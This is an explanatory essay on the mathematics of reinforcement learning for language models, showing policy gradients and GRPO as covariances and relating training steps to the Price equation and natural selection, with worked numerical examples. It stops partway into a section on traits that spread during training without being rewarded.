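# Policy gradients, replicator dynamics and the Price equation: how far learning by reward resembles natural selection

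## Policies and populations: the background and an example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by reward. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population when their bearers leave more offspring. People compared the two long before language models existed. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, a paper on learning as a form of selection, describes a long-held belief that reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour much as natural selection shapes a species. Writers on AI now use evolution to draw conclusions about training, and the reverse. Some of these arguments concern the risks of advanced AI, as in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online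 resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some researchers base the comparison on shared equations. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) started from a description of one training step and arrived at the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait. Reflection's engineers took inspiration from population genetics to forecast which behaviours would spread during training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on their 501-billion-parameter language model. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that natural selection, Bayesian updating and most learning algorithms are special cases of a single law. He adds that this law is a mathematical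 structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and that the Price equation is only a notation for describing change.

If one of these equations holds for anything that has a changing average, then its holding for training is no evidence that training behaves like evolution. Other equations in the family require more assumptions, so we could learn more from finding that they hold for training. Telling these cases apart requires care about what each symbol stands for.

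### A policy

A policy is a rule that gives every possible output a probability. A language model is one example. *Select and Improve* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes a model as assigning each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and uses a reward function that gives each response a 1 or a 0. We call each output an option, a, and its probability its share, π(a). The shares add up to one. The reward r(a) is the number that training assigns to option a, and in general it can be any number.

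A real model has astronomically many options for each prompt, and a different set of shares for every prompt. Three options and one prompt are enough to work things out by hand:

| Option | Share π(a) | Reward r(a) | Share × reward | Advantage A(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The average reward is the sum of the fourth column, 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6. It is what the policy earns per output in the long run. The advantage of an option is its reward minus this average:

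A(a) = r(a) − 1.6

The average of the advantages, weighted by the shares, is always zero. Each advantage also changes as the shares change. C's reward is 4 whatever the policy does, but its advantage of 2.4 would fall to zero if its share rose to 100%, because the average reward would then also be 4.

Algorithms tend to work with advantages because learning from raw rewards can be less effective when the average reward is far from zero. *Policy-gradient methods*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces draft pages of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, includes a test on problems with ten options whose typical reward was about 4 instead of 0. An algorithm that subtracted the average reward learned just as well after this shift, since adding a constant to every reward does not change the advantages. Without the subtraction, it did significantly worse.

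In practice nobody knows the true average reward for a prompt, so the algorithm has to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean, usually also dividing by the group's standard deviation. A group of eight answers from the policy in the table might contain five As, two Bs and one C, with a mean reward of 1.625, which is close to the true average. But 43% of groups of eight (0.9 to the eighth power) contain no C, so they carry no direct information about the best option.

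Training does not set the shares directly. It changes the model's parameters, θ, the adjustable numbers inside it, and these fix the shares. The last step of that computation is usually the softmax function. The model gives every option an unnormalised score z(a), called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into shares:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all options b

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, which gives the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1,000 to every logit, an example from the slides, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

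To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know which way to move the parameters. Suppose for simplicity that the three logits are themselves the parameters. Raise C's logit by 0.1 and the average reward climbs from 1.600 to 1.625. Raise A's logit by 0.1 instead and it drops to 1.564. The gradient is the list of such slopes, one for each parameter, taken for vanishingly small changes. Gradient ascent moves every parameter in proportion to its slope:

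new θ = old θ + η × gradient of the average reward

The step size η sets how far one update goes. Since the slopes are accurate only near the current parameters, a very large step can make the policy worse. When the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of outputs, as it must for a language model, it is performing stochastic gradient ascent. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that with right-or-wrong rewards, several popular algorithms, including GRPO, perform stochastic gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, or on some quantity that rises whenever that probability does.

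### A population

Biologists describe a population by its types and their frequencies, so the same table can represent 100 organisms that reproduce asexually: 60 of type A, 30 of type B and 10 of type C. The third column is now fitness, here meaning the number of offspring each individual leaves before it dies. If all offspring belong to their parent's type, the next generation has 60 As, 60 Bs and 40 Cs, a total of 160, so average fitness is 1.6. C's share has grown from 0.1 to 0.25, a factor of 2.5, which biologists call C's relative fitness.

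Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, call this double reading population-policy equivalence. Their example is a swarm of bees choosing a nest site, where a bee's type is the site it currently favours. Picking a bee at random is mathematically the same as sampling an action from a policy whose probabilities match each type's share of the swarm. A type's fitness corresponds to an action's expected reward, and the swarm's average fitness corresponds to the policy's average reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the equivalence to earlier work by Bloembergen and colleagues.

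This likeness is weak on its own, since the market shares of three firms also add up to one, and a customer picked at random is also a sample from them. A match in how the shares change would make the comparison interesting. The offspring numbers in the table, together with inheritance, determine the next generation, but the rewards determine the next policy only once a learning rule specifies how they change the parameters. With a small η, for example, a reward of 4 will hardly change the share of C.

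As a result, the literature pairs fitness with different things. Soma and colleagues match it with reward. Frank defines relative fitness as the growth that actually occurs, whatever caused it. Soubki and colleagues use the corresponding quantity for a language model, the probability of an output after an update divided by its probability before. This ratio is the relative weight, ω(a), and its definition does not include reward. The two pairings agree only if the learning rule makes an option's growth follow its reward in the right way, which one has to prove for each rule.

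### What natural selection requires

The usual list of requirements comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three principles:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differential fitness: these differences go along with different rates of survival and reproduction.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

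Lewontin held that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. One of his examples is RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme. When experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled in one minute, so they differed in fitness only when the chemical was present.

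Philosophers have found exceptions to these principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* mentions a population whose variants leave equal numbers of offspring, but one does so in half the time. That population evolves even though the variants do not differ in average offspring number. Other systems satisfy the principles but do not evolve, because selection keeps several variants in balance. The principles are more useful as questions to ask about a system than as a strict definition.

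A policy has variation if more than one option has a positive share. Training also needs variation. Davis and Recht note that if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers, fine-tuning cannot make progress. Differential fitness is present if higher-reward options gain share.

Heredity is harder to establish, because a language model's answers have no offspring. The model generates each answer from its parameters, so if C appears again tomorrow, it has not been copied from today's C. Lewontin considered a similar case, the complex molecules that formed by chemical reactions before life began. Existing molecules did not serve as templates for new ones, so he saw no reproduction or heredity, and hence no possibility of natural selection. The comparison is imperfect, because rewarding an answer causes an update that makes similar answers more likely. Whether this counts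 as heredity depends on how strictly heredity is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2021 proposal by Papale that drops reproduction as a requirement and keeps only inheritance at the level of the population, which a policy could plausibly satisfy.

The disagreement is also partly about what "natural selection" means. The encyclopedia distinguishes a capacious usage, which covers Darwin's whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance, from a focused usage, which covers only one component of it. In the Price equation, that component is a covariance. Showing that a training step contains such a covariance establishes selection in the focused sense, but doesn't establish that anything reproduces.

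### Covariance and variance

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Take any two quantities x and y that have a value for each option, and write x̄ and ȳ for their averages under the current shares. Then

Cov(x, y) = Σ π(a) × (x(a) − x̄) × (y(a) − ȳ)

An option raises the sum if it is above average in both quantities or below average in both, and lowers the sum if it is above average in one and below average in the other. Common options get more weight than rare ones.

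Suppose that B and C show their working and A does not. Showing working is then a trait, s(a), which here means any measurable property of an option, rewarded or not. Score it 1 for B and C and 0 for A, so that its average is 0.4. Its covariance with reward is

0.6 × (−0.6) × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 + 0.072 + 0.144 = 0.36

The positive sign means that answers with working earn more on average, but the working may not be the reason, since the reward may depend only on the final answer. Nor does the 0.36 yet describe selection, because it relates a trait to reward, and nothing so far ties reward to a change in shares. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, warns that not every covariance can be interpreted as selection, although every kind of selection can be expressed as a covariance.

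Variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, and it measures spread. For reward, the deviations from the average are the advantages, so the variance is the average squared advantage:

0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 5.76 = 0.216 + 0.048 + 0.576 = 0.84

Option C contributes more than two thirds of the variance, though it has only a tenth of the share. If one option held the whole share, the variance would be zero.

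### Outputs of one model, or many models

"Population" can mean two things in discussions of AI training. The shares in the table might belong to a single model that answers A six times in ten, or to ten separate models, of which six always answer A, three always answer B and one always answers C. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell which. In the single model, C's share can rise only if the model's parameters change. Among the ten models, it can rise without a change to any model's parameters, if someone copies the C model and deletes some of the others. The copies also share everything else about the C model, including its behaviour on every other prompt.

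Soubki and colleagues work with a population of outputs, each of which is a prompt paired with an answer. Psychologists who treat learning as selection apply the same idea to animals. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes a pigeon that pecks a key and receives a food pellet. Pecking then becomes more frequent relative to the bird's other behaviours, and the "population" is everything this one pigeon might do.

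Populations of models come in several forms:

- *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies, a training method that makes many copies of a parent model with random noise added to the parameters, scores each copy for fitness, and builds the next parent from an average of the perturbations weighted by score. The paper likens the difference between this method and reinforcement learning to that between natural selection and conditioning. Even so, no individual copy survives into the next generation, which is unlike most biology.
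- *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the population a level higher and considers selection among training recipes, each with heritable traits of its own.
- *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) comes closest to Darwin's case, with models that copy themselves. Its experimenters found inheritance and variation, but their first replicator copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it. They then built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

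Frank's population also consists of models, defined as alternative settings of the parameters, each with its own weight. To reach ordinary training, which updates one model, Frank lets the differences among these settings shrink until all of them are close to their average. In that limit the mathematics still gives a gradient step, but almost no variation remains among the models. The outputs of a single model still vary as much as before. If an ordinary reinforcement learning run is to count as selection, and selection requires variation, as Lewontin held, then the selection must be among outputs, though it is doubtful whether outputs have heredity.

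## The policy gradient is a covariance between reward and score

In a single model the shares change only when the parameters do, so a comparison with selection has to start from the formula for the parameter update. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models build on REINFORCE, a class of update rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks. The name abbreviates the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In the terms used here, the model produces an option a and the parameters then change by

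η × (r(a) − b) × U(a)

The baseline b is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The score function U(a) is the gradient of log π(a), which points in the direction in which the log-probability of option a rises fastest. Williams proved that when all parameters have the same step size η, the average of this update is η times the gradient of the average reward.

### From the average reward to E[r U]

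Write J for the average reward, ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, and E[...] for an average under the current shares. By definition

J = Σ π(a) × r(a)

The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so differentiating J affects only the shares:

∇J = Σ r(a) × ∇π(a)

This is correct but of no practical use for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. The log-derivative identity turns it into an average, which sampling can estimate. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, the chain rule gives

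U(a) = ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), and therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) × U(a)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × U(a) = E[r U]

An algorithm can now estimate the gradient by drawing some outputs, multiplying each one's reward by its score, and averaging the results. The algorithm has to differentiate the policy but not the reward, so the reward can come from a unit test or a human rater. The method is older than REINFORCE, and *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces it to work from the late 1960s. The paper also notes that if the reward depends on the parameters, the gradient has a further term, the average of ∇r.

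### The score averages to zero

The shares add up to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients must cancel:

E[U] = Σ π(a) × U(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

A covariance equals the average of a product minus the product of the averages. With E[U] = 0, the second part vanishes:

Cov(r, U) = E[r U] − E[r] × E[U] = E[r U] = ∇J

The policy gradient is therefore the covariance between reward and score. The score has one entry for each parameter, so the covariance does too. A parameter goes up if the outputs that raising it would make more likely tend to receive above-average reward. Williams had already remarked that REINFORCE works essentially by measuring a correlation between variations in behaviour and performance.

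The proof assumes only that the shares add up to one and vary smoothly with the parameters. The identity holds for any such policy and any reward, even a meaningless one, so it cannot be evidence that a particular model learns the way a population evolves. It also involves reward, whereas the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues derived for a training step involves relative weight.

The zero average also explains why baselines are harmless. For any constant b,

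E[(r − b) U] = E[r U] − b × E[U] = E[r U]

The baseline can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the output drawn. If b were the drawn output's own reward, every update would be zero.

### The expected update in the example

Take the three options from before, with shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 1, 2 and 4, and one logit per option as the only parameters. Under softmax,

log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(b))

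When one logit rises slightly, the first term changes only if that logit belongs to option a, with slope 1. The second term always changes, and its slope is the share of the option whose logit rose. The score is therefore 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, minus each option's share, as *Policy-gradient methods* also derives. If the model draws A, the score is (1, 0, 0) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.4, −0.3, −0.1).

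The table lists the score and the resulting update for each possible draw, with η set to 1. Entries are in the order A, B, C.

| Option drawn | Score | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06) |
| B | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | (−1.2, 1.4, −0.2) | (−0.24, 0.28, −0.04) |
| C | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) | (−2.4, −1.2, 3.6) | (−1.44, −0.72, 2.16) |
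| Average under the shares | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) |

For example, the average for A is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1.2) + 0.1 × (−2.4) = −0.36. These averages agree closely with the slopes found earlier by raising one logit at a time.

The expected update to each option's logit equals the option's share times its advantage. C's advantage is six times B's, but C has only a third of B's share, so its logit rises twice as fast. The shares themselves change according to a different formula.

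### One sample is not a covariance

Without a baseline, a draw of A raises A's logit by 0.4, although A is the worst option. This happens in six draws out of ten. The expected update still lowers A's logit because the rarer draws of B and C lower it by more. With the baseline of 1.6, a draw of A lowers A's logit by 0.24.

When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every update makes the sampled output more likely. For a unit with two possible outputs, Williams described the result as a kind of biased random walk, which can settle on the worse output. Any baseline between the two rewards fixes this, because every update then favours the better output. Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, uses a running average of recent rewards as the baseline in a model of people practising a throw. Later throws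 shift towards any throw that beats this average and away from any that falls below it.

With three options, single samples are unreliable even with a good baseline. In the last column of the table, drawing C lowers B's logit by 0.72, although B is above average. The baseline mainly reduces noise. The variance of a single update, summed over the three logits, is 3.00 without a baseline and 0.62 with a baseline of 1.6.

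*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the baseline that minimizes the variance. It is not the plain average reward but a weighted average that gives more weight to outputs with large scores. In the example, this baseline is 2.18 and cuts the variance to 0.44. Drawing B would then lower B's logit, because B's reward of 2 is below 2.18, but the expected update would not change.

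A batch works better than one sample if the algorithm centres the rewards by subtracting the batch's mean reward from each. Take the group of eight from before, with five As, two Bs, one C and a mean reward of 1.625. The average of (r − 1.625) × U over the eight is (−0.39, 0.09, 0.30), close to the expected update. Han and Hu proved that centring the rewards, the scores or both always gives the covariance within the sample. Without any centring, the batch gives (−0.35, 0.01, 0.34), because the sampled scores do not average exactly to zero and their average, multiplied by the mean reward, is added to the update. The difference is larger in a group of eight As, which comes up about 1.7% of the time. Such a group raises A's logit by 0.4 without centring and leaves it unchanged with centring.

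Subtracting the group's mean reward slightly shrinks the expected update, because each answer's own reward is part of that mean. For a group of G answers, the subtraction multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 here. The leave-one-out method avoids the shrinkage by comparing each answer's reward with the mean of the others. A slightly larger step size has the same effect, because the factor is the same for every parameter.

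### A language model's answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score of an answer is the sum of the scores of its tokens:

U(answer) = Σ ∇log π(token, given everything before it)

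A single reward for the finished answer multiplies the whole sum, so every token in a correct proof gets the same reward, including any false start the model later corrected. Williams's "episodic" version of REINFORCE has this form, and he reported that it was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps.

The covariance identity carries over unchanged, since an answer is just an option with a complicated probability. It also holds when averaged over prompts. The score averages to zero on each prompt separately, so the expected update depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, not on differences in average reward between easy and hard prompts.

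### GRPO as a covariance divided by a standard deviation

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Write r̄ for the mean reward of a group of answers and σ for the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write out the update that results when one sets aside clipping and the KL penalty (a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself). For answers i = 1 to G,

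update = η × (1/G) × Σ [(r(i) − r̄) / σ] × U(i)

Since σ is the same for every answer in the group, it can move outside the sum. What remains is the centred average from the previous example, so

update = η × Cov(r, U within the group) / σ

This holds exactly for every group, not only on average. In the group of eight, σ is 0.99, so the division barely changes the update. Dividing by σ makes the update independent of the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change it. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the covariance is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

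The division matters more when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, that the model is right with probability p, and that one logit controls p. The covariance of reward and score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.01. In large groups σ is close to the square root of p(1 − p), so the division makes the two updates about 0.5 and 0.1, reducing the gap between them from 25-fold to fivefold. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than the plain policy gradient does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, which rises with p, instead of the success rate itself.

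Some researchers regard this reweighting as a flaw. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a very small σ can make the gradients unstable. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, leaving only the within-group covariance. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update is then (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the success rate.

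The original GRPO also divides each answer's sum of token scores by the answer's length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that this may bias training towards shorter outputs. The update is still a within-group covariance, now between reward and the average score per token. An answer's length depends on what the model writes, so this average need not have a mean of zero under the policy. The covariance therefore no longer equals the gradient of the average reward.

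### Stale samples, clipping and Adam

E[U] is zero only if answers are weighted by their shares under the policy whose score is U. Large training systems often break this condition because they generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the copy of the policy that generates the answers may be several updates old.

Suppose an old copy with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produces the samples for the example policy, and every option earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, yet the expected update without a baseline is (−0.1, 0, 0.1), the old shares minus the current ones. It pulls the model back towards the old copy. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update into two parts, with all averages taken under the shares of the copy that generates:

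expected update = E[r] × E[U] + Cov(r, U)

They call the product of averages "drift" and the covariance "signal". They use drift to explain the results of an experiment in which they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles while slightly altering the weights of the copy that generated its answers. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when they centred the rewards within each group. This fits the formula, because centring makes the average reward, and so the drift, smaller.

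But centring does not remove all drift. A half-finished answer that is going well has an above-average expected reward, so drift returns at that point in the text. Marek and Ryabinin removed it by subtracting the expected score at each token. This matched or beat the usual corrections on models of up to 30 billion parameters, with the copy that generated answers running at reduced numerical precision.

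The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its current share to its share when the old copy generated it. For the three options these ratios are 1.2, 1 and 0.5, and they bring the average score back to zero. The ratio can be enormous for rare outputs, so engineers limit it. Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 raises C's from 0.5 to 0.8. The average weighted score becomes (−0.036, −0.018, 0.054), so a constant reward moves the model again. Han and Hu showed that subtracting the group's mean reward restores a true covariance if the whole answer has one ratio, but not in general if each token has its own.

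GRPO clips per token, and more harshly. Once a token's ratio has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient, and the remaining terms no longer add up to a covariance over the whole group. Clipping has no effect in a run that makes a single update per batch of fresh answers, as *DeepSeekMath* did with 64 answers per question, because all the ratios then equal 1. That run also used a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the earlier model regardless of the reward.

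The optimiser changes the update even when the gradient is an exact covariance. Adam, the usual choice for language models, averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's average by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. On the first step, this keeps little more than the signs, so the gradient (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) becomes roughly (−η, η, η) and B's logit rises as much as C's. Williams allowed each parameter its own step size and proved that the average update still never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. But the proof doesn't cover Adam, because it requires step sizes that do not depend on the sampled output, and Adam computes its step sizes from the sampled gradients.

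## The Price equation applied to a training step

The policy gradient gives the direction in which training moves the parameters. People who train a model often also want to know, for example, whether its answers have become longer or more flattering. These are changes in an average over the model's outputs, and the Price equation splits any such change into two parts. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency.

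### Two sources of change in an average

Let π(a) be the share of option a before an update and π′(a) its share afterwards, so that the relative weight is ω(a) = π′(a) / π(a). Since the new shares add up to one, the relative weights average to one under the old shares:

E[ω] = Σ π(a) × ω(a) = Σ π′(a) = 1

Suppose that option a has trait value s(a) before the update and s(a) + Δs(a) after it. The new average of the trait is

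Σ π′(a) × (s(a) + Δs(a)) = E[ω s] + E[ω Δs]

Subtracting the old average, E[s], gives the change. Because E[ω] = 1, the old average can also be written as E[ω] × E[s], and E[ω s] − E[ω] × E[s] is a covariance. The result is the Price equation:

Δ(average s) = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the options that gained share tend to have high trait values. The transmission term covers changes in the options' own trait values. It weights each change by the option's new share, since π(a) × ω(a) = π′(a).

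In biology, Δs is the difference between a parent and its offspring, which mutation or a poor diet might cause. For a language model, Δs is often zero, because an answer is fixed text and its length is the same whichever version of the model produced it. The transmission term matters for traits inside the model, such as the activity of an internal feature while the model processes the answer. An update can change that activity without changing the text.

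The derivation assumes only that every option with a positive share after the update also had one before, which is always true of a softmax policy. It does not involve reward, gradients or reproduction. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner describes the equation as an identity that follows from definitions, and considers it more useful as a definition of selection than as a way to predict change.

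### Reweighting the example by reward

Calculating with the equation requires a rule for ω. The simplest rule makes each option's growth proportional to its reward, ω(a) = r(a) / J, where J is the average reward, 1.6 in the running example. The 100 organisms whose offspring numbers matched the rewards followed this rule. The last column adds a trait that does not affect the reward, such as how flattering the answer is on a scale from 0 to 1.

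| Option | Old share | Reward | ω | New share | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The average reward under the new shares is 0.375 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.125, a rise of 0.525. The Price equation gives the same figure if reward itself is the trait:

Cov(r / J, r) = Var(r) / J = 0.84 / 1.6 = 0.525

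This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Here the variance is divided by J because ω is fitness relative to the average. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) proves the same result for reinforcement learning, showing that reweighting by reward multiplies the average reward by 1 + Var(r) / J², which is 1.328 here. The paper concludes that a policy that almost always takes the same action can stall, because its reward has hardly any variance.

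The relative gain of 0.328 is also the variance of ω, so it measures how far the shares have moved. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves this equality for policies that imitate their own successes, and concludes that the size of the policy change directly indicates the size of the improvement.

Fisher's theorem covers only the change due to selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it from the Price equation by assuming no mutation. With mutation, the transmission term can be negative, and average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

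The flattery trait starts with an average of 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.36 and ends with 0.075 + 0.1875 + 0.225 = 0.4875. Its rise of 0.1275 is the covariance of ω and s:

0.6 × (−0.375) × (−0.16) + 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.54 = 0.036 + 0.0105 + 0.081 = 0.1275

Average flattery rose because the highest-reward answer happened to be the most flattering, although nobody rewarded flattery itself. Price also wrote the selection term as the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fit line of ω against the trait, here 0.0504 × 2.53. If all three answers had been equally flattering, the variance would have been zero and selection could not have changed the average.

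Now let s be the activity of an internal feature, with the same three starting values, and suppose the update also lowers the feature's activity on answer C from 0.9 to 0.3. The selection term is still 0.1275. The transmission term is C's new share times the change, 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15. The average falls by 0.0225, even though selection favoured the feature.

### REINFORCE as a selection term

REINFORCE enters the equation if the trait is the score function. With s = U and ω = r / J, the selection term is

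Cov(r / J, U) = Cov(r, U) / J = ∇J / J

So the selection term equals the policy gradient divided by the average reward. In the example it is (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) / 1.6 = (−0.225, 0.075, 0.15). These are also the differences between the reweighted and current shares, 0.375 − 0.6, 0.375 − 0.3 and 0.25 − 0.1. If every option has its own logit, the expected REINFORCE update therefore raises the logits of exactly the options that reweighting by reward would make more common, in proportion to the difference.

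The match holds only if no reward is negative and the average reward is positive, because r / J has to serve as a relative weight and shares cannot be negative. The policy gradient has no such restriction. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gradient unchanged but alters the reweighted shares. With rewards of 11, 12 and 14 in place of 1, 2 and 4, C's share would grow from 0.1 to only 0.121. The gradient therefore fixes the direction of the reweighting, but its strength depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

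Also, a REINFORCE update corresponds only to the selection term for the score, not to the total change in the average score. The total change is zero because the score averages to zero under the policy's own shares both before and after the update, so the transmission term must exactly cancel the selection term.

### The reweighted population is a target

In a population of organisms, the reweighted shares are the next generation. REINFORCE only uses them to compute a direction. It then moves the parameters a short way in that direction and samples from the resulting policy.

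Ghosh and colleagues made this precise for positive rewards. Write q for the reweighted shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of shares, is

KL(q, π) = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / π(a))

When q is held fixed, the mismatch depends on the parameters only through the term −Σ q(a) × log π(a), so it decreases fastest in the direction Σ q(a) × U(a) = E[ω U], the selection term from before. An expected REINFORCE update is therefore one gradient step towards the reweighted population q. The step changes the policy's shares, which in turn changes q. Ghosh and colleagues proved that any policy with a smaller mismatch than the current one has a higher average reward, so partial progress towards q is still useful.

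Other methods are designed to reach the target before setting a new one. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, engineers sample answers from a model, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. If answers are either right or wrong, the ones they keep are a sample from the reweighted population. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, studied an idealised form in which the new policy equals the old one times reward over average reward, as in the table above. After k rounds, the shares are proportional to π(a) × r(a)^k. In the example, C goes from 10% to 25% in one round, to 47% in two and to 91% in five. Brun and Sun proved that the procedure converges to the best policy available among options that started with a positive share. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses the same rule as a two-step algorithm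 that collects samples, then fits a new policy to them by supervised learning, weighting each sample by its return. A real language model can only approximate the fit, since it cannot set each answer's share separately.

For an ordinary training run, then, ω can mean either the weight that reward would assign, r / J, or the weight that the update actually produced, π′ / π. The table compares them in the running example. The gradient step uses the expected update with η = 1. The Adam row approximates Adam's first step using the signs of the gradient, with η = 0.2.

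| Update | ω(A) | ω(B) | ω(C) | Change in average reward | Change in average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by reward | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.50 | +0.525 | +0.128 |
| Gradient step | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1.44 | +0.214 | +0.055 |
| First Adam step | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.148 | +0.039 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the outcome depends on the optimiser. Under Adam, B and C grow by the same factor although C's reward is twice B's. The Price equation holds exactly in all three rows if ω is the realised weight for that row. If r / J is used instead, the equation is correct only for the top row, and for the gradient step it gives more than twice the actual rise in flattery.

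Computer scientists encountered this ambiguity long before language models. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applied Price's result to genetic algorithms, search programs that keep a population of candidate solutions and breed from the better ones. He noted that biologists use "fitness" for a type's actual contribution to the next generation, while programmers had started to use it for the score they wanted to maximise, which left them without a word for the actual contribution. The score and the contribution can differ a good deal. In tournament selection, for example, a candidate's contribution depends on its rank in the population, not the size of its score.

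The realised weight also depends on chance. Without a baseline, a draw of A raises A's share even if every option earns the same reward, so ω differs between equally good options. Gardner shows how to remove chance from the selection term by averaging each ω over all possible outcomes of the update. An engineer who has run the training once has seen only one of those outcomes.

### Trait hitchhiking in trained models

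Soubki and colleagues used the realised ω to study traits that the reward function does not explicitly target, but that rise or fall because training moves probability between outputs. They call this "trait hitchhiking". One of their comparisons is with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

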